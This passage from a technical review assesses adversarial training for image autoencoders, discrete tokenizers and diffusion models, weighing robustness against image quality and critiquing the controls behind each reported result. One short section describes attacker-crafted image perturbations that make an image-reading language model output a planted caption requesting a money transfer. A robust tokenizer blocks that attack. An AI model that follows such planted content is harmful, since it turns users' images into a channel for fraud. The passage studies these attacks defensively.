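Among the VAEs, the Smooth Encoder gave the best protection on three of the four datasets, and AVAE was slightly ahead on MNIST. The Smooth Encoder's FID was 3% to 10% worse than the ordinary VAE's, and the β-TCVAE's was 5% to 8% worse. Adversarial training therefore improved robustness much more than the disentangling penalty did, with a similar loss in the quality of generated images. The comparison does not include the Seatbelt-VAE, RAVEN or the MCMC correction.

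The models ranked in much the same order when compared by the accuracy of classifiers on their latents. On SVHN, accuracy under attack with an L2 budget of 1 was 25.6% for the VAE, 30.1% for the β-TCVAE, 44.4% for the Smooth Encoder and 59.2% for Saseendran and colleagues' model. That model also had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.0% compared with 61.7% for the VAE.

The most robust model, in the last row of the table, also has the best FID, and the claim in the paper's title is based on this result. But that model differs from the VAEs in other ways besides being trained on adversarial examples. Saseendran and colleagues separated the effect of adversarial training from the effect of these other differences by training the same autoencoder on MNIST without adversarial examples.

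| Version of the autoencoder | Similarity at L2 budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 38.9 |
| Adversarial examples, latents not tied to clean partners | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 40.2 |
| Full method | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 39.4 |

The autoencoder already had a better FID than the VAE before any adversarial training, so its lead in generation quality comes from the base model. Adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. It made FID about 1% worse, a small difference that may be due to chance.

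Neither measure in the comparison would detect a blurred reconstruction. Similarity compares the model's clean output with its attacked output, so a model that always produced the same grey picture would score a perfect 1. FID is computed on newly generated images, which do not involve the encoder. Saseendran and colleagues warn that tying the latents together too strongly will make reconstructions worse. Their experiment supports the claim that adversarial training need not make the images an autoencoder generates worse, at least for digits, but they did not measure how it affects the accuracy of reconstructions.

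## Post-training the autoencoders inside large image generators

Retraining a large image generator's autoencoder from scratch would also mean retraining the diffusion model that learned to produce its latents. Researchers who want a more robust autoencoder therefore usually post-train the finished one, continuing its training briefly with a new loss. Many update only the encoder or only the decoder, and that choice limits which kinds of output quality can change.

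A text-to-image system makes new pictures with its diffusion model and decoder, without using the encoder. Post-training only the encoder, as in the AVAE experiment with a frozen decoder, therefore leaves these pictures unchanged. It can change reconstructions, edits that start from an uploaded photograph, and the output of any diffusion model later trained on the new latents. Post-training the decoder changes every picture the system makes.

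### SRL-VAE

In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) post-trained the encoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. They argue that researchers had overlooked adversarial training for generative models because they expected it to reduce fidelity, and that their method, SRL-VAE, improves both quality and robustness. It works as follows:

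1. Ten steps of PGD look for a perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel that disrupts the encoder.
2. The encoder trains on the perturbed images while the decoder stays frozen, so the new latents have to remain readable to the old decoder.
3. An "originality loss" penalises the encoder for moving away from the latents it produced before post-training.

The training used 100,000 images and 5,000 steps and took seven hours on four A5000 graphics cards, far less than the original training of such a model. Lee and colleagues then measured reconstructions of clean pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

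| Measure | Original autoencoder | SRL-VAE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| rFID (lower is better) | 8.79 | 7.92 | 10% better |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 23.68 dB | 24.46 dB | 0.78 dB better |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.15 | slightly worse |

The gain in PSNR corresponds to about 16% less squared pixel error. The LPIPS scores have only two decimals, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02. Slightly smoother pictures would raise PSNR and worsen LPIPS, and the toy autoencoder does predict smoother pictures. But it also predicts a higher squared error on clean images, and here the squared error fell. The toy model starts from perfect copying, whereas Stable Diffusion's developers trained its autoencoder on a mixture of pixel error, perceptual distance and a discriminator loss, so its squared error probably still had room to fall.

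When Lee and colleagues removed the originality loss, rFID rose to 15.46, far worse than the original autoencoder's 8.79. Adversarial training of the encoder therefore damaged reconstructions when nothing tied the latents to their old positions. The originality loss can explain why the full method avoids this damage, but not why it improves rFID to 7.92, because the loss only pulls the encoder back towards the original. That improvement must come from either the adversarial examples or the additional training.

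### Whether the adversarial examples improved reconstruction

Lee and colleagues did not run a control in which the same encoder was post-trained on clean images for equally long, so their results do not separate these two causes.

A control experiment in *EQ-VAE* (Kouzelis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters. They post-trained the same family of autoencoders for a different purpose: they shrank or rotated the latent and trained the autoencoder to decode it into an equally shrunk or rotated picture. As a control, they continued training one copy on its ordinary loss for the same five epochs, about 50,000 steps with 10 images each. The table gives their results on ImageNet, where a small diffusion model, DiT-B/2, generated the new images.

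| Autoencoder | rFID | FID of newly generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 43.8 |
| Five more epochs on the ordinary loss | 0.81 | 43.5 |
| Five epochs of EQ-VAE | 0.82 | 34.1 |

In the control (middle row), ordinary training improved reconstructions as much as EQ-VAE did, so only the improvement in generated images comes from the new loss. Ordinary training lowered rFID by 10%, the same proportion as in SRL-VAE. This match doesn't prove that ordinary training also explains SRL-VAE's improvement, because Kouzelis and colleagues trained the decoder as well, took ten times as many steps and tested on different images.

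PSNR can also rise without adversarial examples. Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders* describes two versions of the Stable Diffusion autoencoder in which only the decoder received further training, on clean images. The first kept the original mixture of pixel and perceptual losses and raised PSNR on COCO from 23.4 to 23.8 dB. The second continued training with more weight on squared error and reached 24.5 dB, a larger gain than SRL-VAE's. Its rFID was 4.70, better than the original's 4.99 but worse than the first version's 4.42, and Stability AI describes its output as somewhat smoother. The original autoencoder therefore had room to improve on both measures, but these versions took hundreds of thousands of steps, so they don't show what 5,000 clean steps would have done for Lee and colleagues' encoder.

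Given the results of Krainovic and colleagues, a second control is needed, with random noise in place of PGD. Until someone runs both controls, SRL-VAE is good evidence that adversarial post-training can leave reconstruction roughly intact, but weak evidence that the adversarial training improves reconstruction.

### Training a generator on the new latents

Lee and colleagues also trained two copies of DiT-B/2 for 50,000 steps, one on the original latents and one on SRL-VAE's. The generated images had FIDs of 91.54 and 91.27 respectively, a difference of 0.3%. Kouzelis and colleagues trained the same type of model on the original latents for 400,000 steps and reached an FID of 43.5, so the models in the SRL-VAE comparison were far from finished. At that stage, most of the FID probably reflects how little the generator has learned, which could easily hide a modest advantage or disadvantage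 of the latents.

EQ-VAE lowered FID by about a fifth with the same generator, which shows that the arrangement of the latents can matter a great deal. Kouzelis and colleagues link this improvement to simpler latents, since their estimate of the smallest number of variables needed to describe the latents fell from 62 to 39. Adversarial training might simplify latents too, because it makes an encoder ignore faint differences between pictures. If SRL-VAE has such an effect, it was too small to appear in a short run.

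Cemgil and colleagues trained VAE encoders against PGD attacks in their work on Smooth Encoders, five years before Lee and colleagues presented SRL-VAE as the first adversarial training of VAEs. Unlike the earlier work, SRL-VAE uses a pretrained autoencoder from a widely used image generator, and an originality loss that keeps it compatible with the old decoder.

### The strength of the attacks on SRL-VAE

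Lee and colleagues report the largest effect on PhotoGuard, which protects pictures by adding perturbations that push their latents towards a misleading target. Edits of protected pictures had an FID of 221.1 with the original encoder and 68.42 with SRL-VAE, so the new encoder removed much of the damage that PhotoGuard was meant to cause.

Lee and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations against the new encoder. If they computed them against the original encoder, the test measures how well SRL-VAE resists an attack aimed at a different network. Such attacks are much easier to resist, as Mądry and colleagues found with their classifier.

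The easier test is still realistic for someone who wants to edit a protected photograph, because the owner computed the perturbation before publishing the picture and cannot change the copies already online. But the result is little evidence of how the system would withstand an attacker who knows that it uses SRL-VAE and can obtain the weights. Testing this would require a new attack on the post-trained encoder at the same budget, preferably with several objectives, because GRILL revealed damage in autoencoders that older attacks had missed.

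### Robust discrete tokenizers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues used stronger tests when they post-trained two discrete tokenizers, TiTok and UniTok. The defence trains the encoder against their label-free attack, which shifts the encoder's vectors $h_i$ before rounding:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\sum_i\big\|h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta)-h_i^{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the encoder being trained, and $h_i^{\text{orig}}(x)$ is the vector that the original encoder produced for the clean picture. This one term replaces both the adversarial loss and the originality loss in SRL-VAE. An encoder that returned the same output for every picture would have a high loss, because the targets are fixed and differ from picture to picture. A perturbation of zero is within the budget, so a low worst-case loss guarantees that clean pictures also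 keep nearly the same vectors.

If the new vector is still nearest to the same codebook entry, rounding gives the same token and removes the remaining error.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained only the encoder, keeping the codebook, the decoder and every model that uses the tokens frozen. Training lasted one epoch on ImageNet, with ten steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. They then placed the new encoders in three larger systems. FuseLIP uses TiTok's tokens to classify pictures and to find a picture that matches a query. UniTok can classify pictures directly, and it also supplies tokens to a language model that answers questions about images. Each cell gives average accuracy on clean pictures, then under attack at a budget of 4/255.

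| Budget during training | FuseLIP, classification and retrieval | UniTok, classification | UniTok with a language model, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 77.3% / 0.6% | 84.1% / 0.0% | 66.9% / 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 74.6% / 27.0% | 82.4% / 36.0% | 62.5% / 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 72.2% / 38.3% | 77.8% / 50.1% | 59.1% / 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 68.1% / 40.0% | 72.8% / 51.5% | 57.5% / 40.0% |
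| 16/255 | 63.5% / 40.6% | 66.7% / 49.3% | 54.6% / 38.6% |

The results follow the pattern seen in classifiers. A small training budget gives substantial robustness and lowers clean accuracy by about two to four points. Beyond 8/255, clean accuracy keeps falling while robustness hardly rises, or even declines. Clean accuracy falls more when the task requires finer distinctions. At a training budget of 8/255, UniTok's clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.8% on ten easily separated classes, but from 67.3% to 58.3% on all thousand ImageNet classes.

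These attacks used the gradients of the complete defended system and the correct answers, so they are much better evidence than a test with old perturbations. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues passed the gradient through that step unchanged.

The label-free attack alone would have greatly overstated the encoders' robustness. On ImageNet, the UniTok encoder trained at 8/255 scored 61.5% under the label-free attack at 4/255, slightly above its clean score, probably because the two figures come from different samples of images. It scored 23.6% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks that uses labels. The label-free attack also missed harmful perturbations within its budget on TiTok. At 2/255, it changed none of the tokens of the encoder trained at 8/255, but the attack with labels lowered FuseLIP's accuracy on the ten easy classes from 89.6% to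 69.0%. FuseLIP receives only the tokens, so the attack with labels must have changed some of them.

Training a complete classifier with labels protected the classifier's own task better, but the resulting tokenizer was of little use for other tasks. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put it into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on two retrieval tests dropped from over 60% to 32% on one and 15% on the other. Each training step also took more than twice as long, because the gradient had to pass through the whole system.

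In a few examples, an attacker tried to make the language model give a caption of the attacker's choice, such as a request to transfer money to a certain account. The model produced the chosen text with the original tokenizer but still described the picture with the robust one.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not measure image quality. They show sample reconstructions but report no rFID, PSNR or LPIPS, and they did not test image generation. An existing generator that produces UniTok or TiTok tokens would make the same pictures as before, because the codebook and decoder are unchanged. A generator trained on tokens from the new encoder could do better or worse. The loss of accuracy on fine-grained classes suggests that the new tokens carry less detail. That might harm reconstruction, but classifier accuracy measures this only indirectly.

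### Random errors in the latent

Other researchers perturb latents to improve generated images rather than to defend against attacks. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a mismatch between how a tokenizer's decoder is trained and how it is used. The decoder learns from the correct tokens of real images. A generator that predicts tokens one after another gets some of them wrong, so the decoder has to make an image from combinations it never saw in training.

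Their tokenizer, RobusTok, trains on imitations of these errors. In 10% of the training images, the training procedure replaces tokens with entries drawn at random from their 100 nearest neighbours in the codebook, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the original image anyway. The strength of the perturbation falls by half during training. *Robust Latent Matters* (2025) had introduced the same kind of perturbation a few months earlier. This perturbation is not adversarial training, because the replacements are random rather than chosen to do the most harm.

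A similar experiment in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) uses pretrained recognition networks as encoders and adds noise to the latents while training the decoder. Each pair of scores in the table compares training without and with perturbed latents. The first two rows use the same tokenizer design and codebook size but different sizes of the LlamaGen generator.

| System | rFID, without → with | FID of generated images, without → with |
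|---|---|---|
| RobusTok, smaller generator | 0.91 → 1.02 | 13.58 → 9.47 |
| RobusTok, larger generator | 0.91 → 1.02 | 7.90 → 6.47 |
| DINOv2 encoder | 0.49 → 0.57 | 4.81 → 4.28 |
| SigLIP2 encoder | 0.53 → 0.82 | 6.69 → 4.93 |
| MAE encoder | 0.16 → 0.28 | 16.14 → 8.38 |

In every row, reconstructions got worse and generated images got better. With the DINOv2 encoder, both effects grew as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, rFID rose to 0.60 and the FID of generated images fell to 4.20. A decoder that tolerates errors in the latent is less able to use the latent's smallest differences, so it loses detail when the latent is correct but produces better images when the latent has errors. β-VAEs showed a similar tradeoff as β rose.

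Too much perturbation worsens both reconstructed and generated images. When Qiu and colleagues perturbed half of the training images instead of a tenth, rFID rose to 3.97 and generation also got worse. Keeping the perturbation at full strength throughout training also raised rFID, to 1.58.

Qiu and colleagues propose measuring this tolerance with pFID, the FID of reconstructions after 50% to 90% of the tokens are randomly replaced. RobusTok lowered pFID from 6.98 to 2.28, as expected, since it was trained on such replacements. Among tokenizers with codebooks of the same size, pFID generally predicted the quality of generated images better than rFID did. The relation is loose, though, since two tokenizers with 8,192 codebook entries had pFIDs of 3.55 and 7.91, yet the smaller LlamaGen generator reached an FID of about 25.5 with both.

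Random replacements imitate a generator's errors only roughly, because a real generator makes systematic mistakes. Qiu and colleagues therefore added a post-training stage for the decoder:

1. The encoder turns a real picture into tokens.
2. The finished generator replaces some of the tokens with its own predictions.
3. The decoder trains to return the original picture from this mixture, while the encoder and codebook stay frozen.

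With a stronger generator of 461 million parameters, post-training lowered RobusTok's FID from 1.60 to 1.36. It also helped three other tokenizers, including one whose latents come from a diffusion model, but the share of original tokens had to be high. For LlamaGen's own tokenizer, keeping 95% of them improved FID from 3.80 to 3.51, but keeping 70% worsened it to 4.60. With too many generated tokens, the mixture probably no longer shows the original picture, so the decoder learns from a wrong target.

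RobusTok's post-training resembles adversarial training in that both train on the failures of a current model. In adversarial training, however, PGD finds errors that an attacker would choose, which a generator may never make. Qiu and colleagues did not try worst-case replacements, so their experiments cannot show whether these would improve generation more or would use up the decoder's capacity on errors that do not occur. They also did not attack RobusTok, so its resistance to optimised perturbations is unknown.

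SRL-VAE could not have benefited in this way because its decoder was frozen. Its small changes in reconstruction and RobusTok's larger gains in generation come from different parts of the autoencoder, so the results do not contradict each other.

### Poisoned training data and artists' protections

A more robust encoder also changes who can use a picture against its owner's wishes. Developers have a reason to want one because Nightshade, from the makers of Glaze, alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong meaning of a word. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to people and to ordinary classifiers, but its features resemble those of a cat. Many concepts have few pictures in the training data, so a few dozen altered ones can noticeably shift what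 the model draws. The damage can spread to related words, for example from "dog" to "wolf" and "puppy".

Lee and colleagues also tested SRL-VAE against Nightshade and report that it made the model more robust. This kind of protection has legitimate uses, because anyone can poison pictures on the web, including people with no claim to them, and the errors affect every user of the finished model. Even a developer who trains only on licensed pictures needs to guard against tampered files. Robust tokenizers also protect users of image-reading language models from captions planted by an attacker.

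Artists and photographers have an equally serious interest in keeping image protections effective. A model adapted to a few of an artist's works can imitate the style, and one adapted to private photographs can produce fake pictures of a particular person. Nightshade lets artists make unauthorised training costly. For pictures that are already public, Nightshade and tools such as PhotoGuard may be the only technical obstacle left, and a robust encoder weakens them. SRL-VAE's success in lowering FID from 221.1 to 68.42 also means that the protection the photograph's owner relied on has failed.

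The work on tokenizers has the same conflict. Bhagwatkar and colleagues expect that attacks like theirs will also be used to prevent unwanted editing, but their own defence would make this protection harder. In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that contrastive adversarial training of the autoencoder substantially weakened all nine protections they tested, and they call for more robust protections.

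An owner perturbs a picture once, before publication, and every copy carries that perturbation, so someone who wants to use the picture can wait for an encoder that resists it. The makers of protective tools could optimise new perturbations against robust encoders, perhaps against several at once, but the new perturbations would probably have to be more visible, and they would protect only pictures that are not yet public.

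Adversarial training cannot resolve this conflict because it trains the encoder to ignore a perturbation regardless of who added it or why. A developer who wants to exclude poisoned files and still respect an artist's refusal needs a separate record of which pictures their owners have released for training. For editing tools, where a user uploads a single photograph, the record would also have to cover pictures the developer has never seen.

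## Diffusion experiments that test robustness

Briglia and colleagues tested adversarial training on diffusion models that generate images from random noise alone, without a text prompt. They trained on CIFAR-10, on CelebA portraits of 64 by 64 pixels, and on LSUN Bedroom, which has 303,000 bedroom photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Adversarial training helped protect the models from corrupted training images, and it helped protect the generation process from someone who disturbs it. But when the training images were clean and nobody disturbed the generation process, adversarially trained models made much worse pictures than ordinary ones.

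### The training objective

The loss is the ordinary diffusion loss plus the equivariance penalty $\lambda_t\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t',t)-[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta]\|^2$, where $x_t'$ is the noisy image $x_t$ with the perturbation $\delta$ added to its noise. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar loss, but to reduce the mismatch between training and sampling.

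The permitted size of $\delta$ depends on the step:

$$r(t)=\frac{(1-\bar\alpha_t)+\gamma b}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is 8/255, and $b$ is a random number between 0.5 and 2. The formula for $x_t'$ multiplies $\delta$ by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so each value in the noisy image can shift by at most $(1-\bar\alpha_t)+\gamma b$. This limit shrinks during generation because large shifts at the later steps would smooth away the picture's content. The table shows the limit for $b=1$.

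| Signal share $\bar\alpha_t$ | Standard deviation of the noise | Largest permitted shift | Shift divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.41 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 3.1 |

Briglia and colleagues added the constant $\gamma b$ to keep the shift from vanishing, so that the penalty still acts near the end of generation. At that stage, however, the permitted shift is larger than the noise. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, a shift of 0.031 is about four brightness levels. The denoiser learns to treat variation of that strength as noise, although real texture can be just as faint.

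The weight $\lambda_t$ is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the perturbation, so the squared penalty grows in proportion to the perturbation's size rather than its square. A constant, $\lambda=0.3$, sets the overall strength. Briglia and colleagues report that $\lambda=0.5$ smoothed the images too much and that low values left noise in them.

To find $\delta$, the training program uses a cheap attack with one gradient step:

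1. Draw a random perturbation, with every value between $-r(t)$ and $r(t)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the squared difference between the noise predictions for the perturbed and unperturbed images.
3. Move every value by $r(t)/\sqrt3$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull any value outside the permitted range back to its edge.

This attack maximises the change in the prediction, whereas training minimises a penalty that measures how far that change is from $\delta$. If a perturbation left the denoiser's prediction unchanged, its penalty would be large, but the attack would not select it. In TRADES, by contrast, the attack and the penalty use the same quantity.

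An ordinary training step requires one prediction and one backward pass to update the weights. The new loss requires a second prediction with its own backward pass, and the attack requires another backward pass. Briglia and colleagues estimate that training takes about 2.5 times as much computation as it does for an ordinary model. Generating a picture takes the same amount of computation as before.

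They also tried the invariance penalty used for classifiers, which gave an FID of 356.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.2 for an ordinary model. On artificial three-dimensional data lying near a plane, the invariant model generated points that missed the plane altogether.

### The cost on clean training data

Each cell below gives the FID of the ordinary model, then the FID of the adversarially trained model. In the lower two rows, 90% of the training images contain Gaussian noise with the stated standard deviation, which is about 13 or 25 brightness levels. Briglia and colleagues always compared the generated images with clean images.

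| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.2 → 28.68 | 3.49 → 19.83 | 9.90 → 57.13 |
| 90% with noise of 0.1 | 58.05 → 24.70 | 54.90 → 14.54 | 53.81 → 44.07 |
| 90% with noise of 0.2 | 102.68 → 24.81 | 96.03 → 16.53 | 95.85 → 44.27 |

On clean data, adversarial training increased FID fourfold on CIFAR-10 and nearly sixfold on the other two datasets, which Briglia and colleagues call a "slight increase". When they generated images with DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding fresh noise at each step, FID rose by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.8, partly because the ordinary models did worse with this sampler.

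Briglia and colleagues suggest in an appendix that their model's FID is worse because the model removes background noise that is typical of CIFAR-10 pictures. This is a plausible partial explanation, since details that viewers don't notice can change FID a lot. But the Inception Score also fell, from 8.95 to 7.04. That score is calculated only from the generated pictures and is higher when they are varied and a classifier recognises each object with confidence, so removing background clutter should not lower it much. Briglia and colleagues also write that the smoothing removes fine detail and reduces the variety of the output, which is the loss that the toy denoiser predicts for faint components.

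A lower $\lambda$ might reduce the loss of image quality. Sample bedrooms from models trained with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 show less smoothing at the lower settings, and longer training brought back some detail. Briglia and colleagues give no FIDs for these comparisons, so we can't tell from them how much quality a lower $\lambda$ would preserve.

The adversarially trained model did better when it generated pictures in fewer steps. With clean CIFAR-10 training data, the results were:

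| Sampling steps | Ordinary FID | Adversarially trained FID |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 224.38 | 37.89 |
| 500 | 28.07 | 24.34 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 28.68 |

Briglia and colleagues present this as faster sampling. The advantage at 500 steps is small, and the ordinary model had the better Inception Score there, 8.46 against 7.53. The ordinary model's 224.38 at 300 steps is surprisingly bad. Other diffusion models work with 100 steps or fewer when the noise schedule is adapted to the shorter run, so the collapse probably has more to do with how the steps were skipped than with the model itself. A user who wants good pictures quickly would do better with an ordinary model and a sampler designed for few steps.

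When Briglia and colleagues halved the adversarially trained model's steps to 500, its images improved, with sharper objects and brighter colours. This may be because each step smooths the picture a little, so fewer steps leave more detail.

### Memorisation

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce training pictures almost exactly, which can expose private or copyrighted images. Briglia and colleagues trained two models on clean CIFAR-10, one of them adversarially, and generated 50,000 pictures with each. They compared these pictures with the training set using features from the recognition network DINOv2, where a similarity of 0.9 or more means roughly the same picture. The adversarially trained model produced fewer of these near-copies, and its similarity scores were lower across the whole distribution.

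Loss of detail is a simpler explanation for this result than better generalisation. A model that smooths away detail will produce fewer close matches to detailed photographs, even if it has memorised their composition. A fair control would blur the ordinary model's output by a similar amount before the comparison, or use an ordinary model whose training was stopped early, at an FID of about 28. *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) includes neither control. The preprint's abstract lists "preventing memorization" among the method's abilities, but the published abstract weakens this to reduced memorisation, which fits the evidence better.

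### Noisy training data

When the training images were noisy, adversarial training improved FID on every dataset, as the toy denoiser predicts. In early tests on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it lowered FID from 97.6 to 83.8 at a noise level of 0.1 and from 129.4 to 80.3 at 0.2. The method still helped on these more varied images, but the output remained poor.

The adversarial search was essential at the lower noise level. When Briglia and colleagues kept the penalty but used random perturbations, FID on CIFAR-10 was 79.21 at a noise level of 0.1 and 68.04 at 0.2. They describe the random version as far below the baselines, but at 0.1 it was worse than the ordinary model's 58.05. The comparison slightly favours the adversarial version because its perturbations are larger. If the gradient's sign is unrelated to the random start, the extra step raises their root-mean-square size by about 18%.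 That probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 79.21 and the adversarial version's 24.70. In the linear models of a denoiser, random noise could have the same effect as adversarial search, so real networks depart from the theory here.

In the table of results, the adversarially trained models oddly got better FIDs from noisy training data than from clean data on all three datasets. The appendices do not explain this. One possible reason is that the noise partly makes up for the smoothing. The noise adds faint variation to the training images and the penalty removes some of the faint variation, so the amount left may be closer to that in real photographs than the amount in the over-smoothed output of the model trained on clean images. This closer match would improve FID even if some of the variation were leftover noise instead of texture.

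The DDIM results fit this only in part. With that sampler, noisy data still improved FID on CIFAR-10, from 31.20 to about 25. But FID worsened on CelebA, from 17.59 to 17.98 and then 20.24, and on LSUN Bedroom, from 48.80 to 48.90 and then 61.98. Briglia and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may also be due to chance. The ordinary model trained on clean images beat every adversarially trained one by a wide margin, so the results don't show that noise in the training set is good for a model.

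The method's practical advantage is that it needs no information about the noise, which earlier methods often require. The method in *How much is a noisy image worth?* (Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis, 2024), for example, uses the strength of the noise and labels marking which images are noisy. Briglia and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 without reliable labels and got FIDs of 94.5 to 109.7 on noisy data, compared with about 25 for their own method. This shows that the older method depends on its labels, but the test was harsh. In one version, only 10% of the labels were correct, whereas random guessing would get half right. On clean data, where its labels were correct, the older method did better, with an FID of 14.0 compared with 28.7 for adversarial training.

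Noise can be corrected more precisely when its covariance is known. *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (Urbański, della Maggiora and Yakimovich, 2026) uses the covariance of the noise in each image to calculate how the noise shifts the model's predictions, then subtracts that shift. Its models learn from noisy images alone, whereas Briglia and colleagues always left 10% of the images clean and name fully corrupted data as future work. It is realistic to know the covariance for images from a microscope or a medical scanner, but not for pictures collected from the web.

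Other researchers handle unknown corruption without an attack, by giving suspicious images less weight in training. *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (Li and Dong, 2026) reduces the influence of any example with a large denoising error. One version multiplies the example's gradient by $e^{-m/4}$, where $m$ is the weighted squared error. The best version lowered FID from 93.0 to 77.5 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the data contaminated, and needed little extra computation. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026) applies a similar method to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns the direction in which a noisy image should move. It keeps a running score of each image's error and counts errors near the clean end of the path from noise to image more heavily, because corruption is easier to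 see there.

Reweighting assumes that corrupted images do not dominate the training set, so it is not an obvious substitute for adversarial training when 90% are noisy. Kurucu and colleagues also warn that rare but valid images can have large errors and lose weight along with the corrupted ones. Reweighting may therefore lose unusual images, much as adversarial training loses faint detail, because neither method can distinguish valid content from corruption.

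Adding the adversarial loss late in training could save computing time. Briglia and colleagues trained CelebA models in the ordinary way and used the loss only for the last 100 epochs. FID was 23.3 at a noise level of 0.1 and 25.8 at 0.2, far better than the 65.4 and 100.68 of the ordinary models in the same test. The late-start FIDs were still roughly 60% higher than the 14.54 and 16.53 for full adversarial training in the main results, although Briglia and colleagues call the two similar.

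### Attacks during generation

All the corruption in those training sets was random. To test resistance to optimised perturbations, Briglia and colleagues attacked the generation process. At each attacked step, the program computes the average image the sampler would move to next, then changes the current noisy image to shift that average as far as possible. No value may change by more than the standard deviation of the noise the sampler adds at that step.

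They attacked between 250 and 1,000 of the 1,000 steps. Each cell gives the ordinary model's FID, then the adversarially trained model's.

| Attack | 250 steps | 500 steps | 750 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.8 / 19.29 | 131.7 / 52.0 | 190.4 / 90.7 | 243.4 / 127.7 |
| PGD with 20 gradient steps | 55.7 / 22.7 | 134.5 / 55.8 | 200.3 / 98.1 | 248.1 / 128.6 |
| PGD averaged over five noise draws | 57.6 / 25.9 | 132.7 / 61.2 | 195.99 / 100.2 | 248.6 / 132.6 |

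The adversarially trained model had a lower FID in every test, though Briglia and colleagues consider both models to have failed at generation once the attack covered 750 steps. The model had some resistance to PGD even though it was trained against an attack with a single gradient step, which Mądry and colleagues found can leave a classifier with none. Averaging over noise draws did only slightly more damage than plain PGD.

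However, the adversarially trained model scored better under light attack than without one. The Inception Scores published with this test suggest that it used CIFAR-10. When trained on clean data, the model scored 28.68 without an attack and between 19.29 and 25.9 with 250 steps under attack (lower is better). The appendices do not explain this improvement either. The most likely reason is again the smoothing, since the attack adds variation that the over-smoothed pictures lacked.

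FID is a poor measure of this model's robustness, because an attack can damage individual images while improving the score of the whole set. A better test would generate each image twice from the same random numbers, once with the attack and once without, and measure the difference with PSNR or LPIPS.

Three other things limit the evidence. The attack targets one denoising step at a time and ignores the finished image, so an attack on the whole chain might find worse perturbations. PGD also moved each value by only a twentieth of the budget per step, so a value that started in the wrong direction could not reach the opposite limit in 20 PGD steps. Finally, there was no control with random perturbations of the same size. Any extra disturbance leaves the image noisier than the denoiser expects, and adversarial training teaches a model to remove surplus noise. Some of the gap between the two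 models may come from this rather than from resistance to optimised patterns.

### Who could disturb the intermediate steps

This attack requires the model's weights and the ability to change its memory while it generates. Someone with that much access could simply replace the finished picture. Briglia and colleagues say they do not intend the attack to be practical, and use it to study how sensitive generation is to small disturbances.

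A compromised software library comes closest to a realistic route of attack. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes malicious code that replaces a diffusion model's random-number generator, giving the attacker control of the starting noise and all the noise added later. With a deterministic sampler, controlling the starting noise is enough to steer the model to a picture the attacker chose in advance, whatever the user's prompt. Briglia and colleagues did not test attacks on the starting noise, and an attacker of this kind would not have to stay within their limit on the size of each disturbance.

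Someone with the weights may also perturb intermediate steps to test whether a particular recording was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation* (2026) does this with PGD. The attacker runs the model privately and judges membership from its sensitivity to the perturbation. Adversarial training changes that sensitivity, so it might make the result less reliable, but Briglia and colleagues measured memorisation only by the similarity of finished pictures.

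Attackers can influence the intermediate denoising steps more easily when the model takes an input. Some robots and driving systems plan movements with diffusion or flow matching, and every denoising step depends on the camera image. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a printed-style adversarial patch in a robot's camera view does the most damage when the attacker optimises it against the earliest denoising steps, because the later steps carry the error forward. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that pixel changes of 8/255 moved a diffusion-based driving planner's path by 2 to 5 metres, even with 20 denoising steps.

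These attacks are a much better reason to want a robust denoiser. Briglia and colleagues' training allows the largest shifts at the early steps, where the robot was most vulnerable. But their models had no camera input. An attacker who alters camera input changes the information that guides the denoiser as well as the state it works on, so training against disturbed states may not protect against these attacks.

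### Attacks through an input photograph

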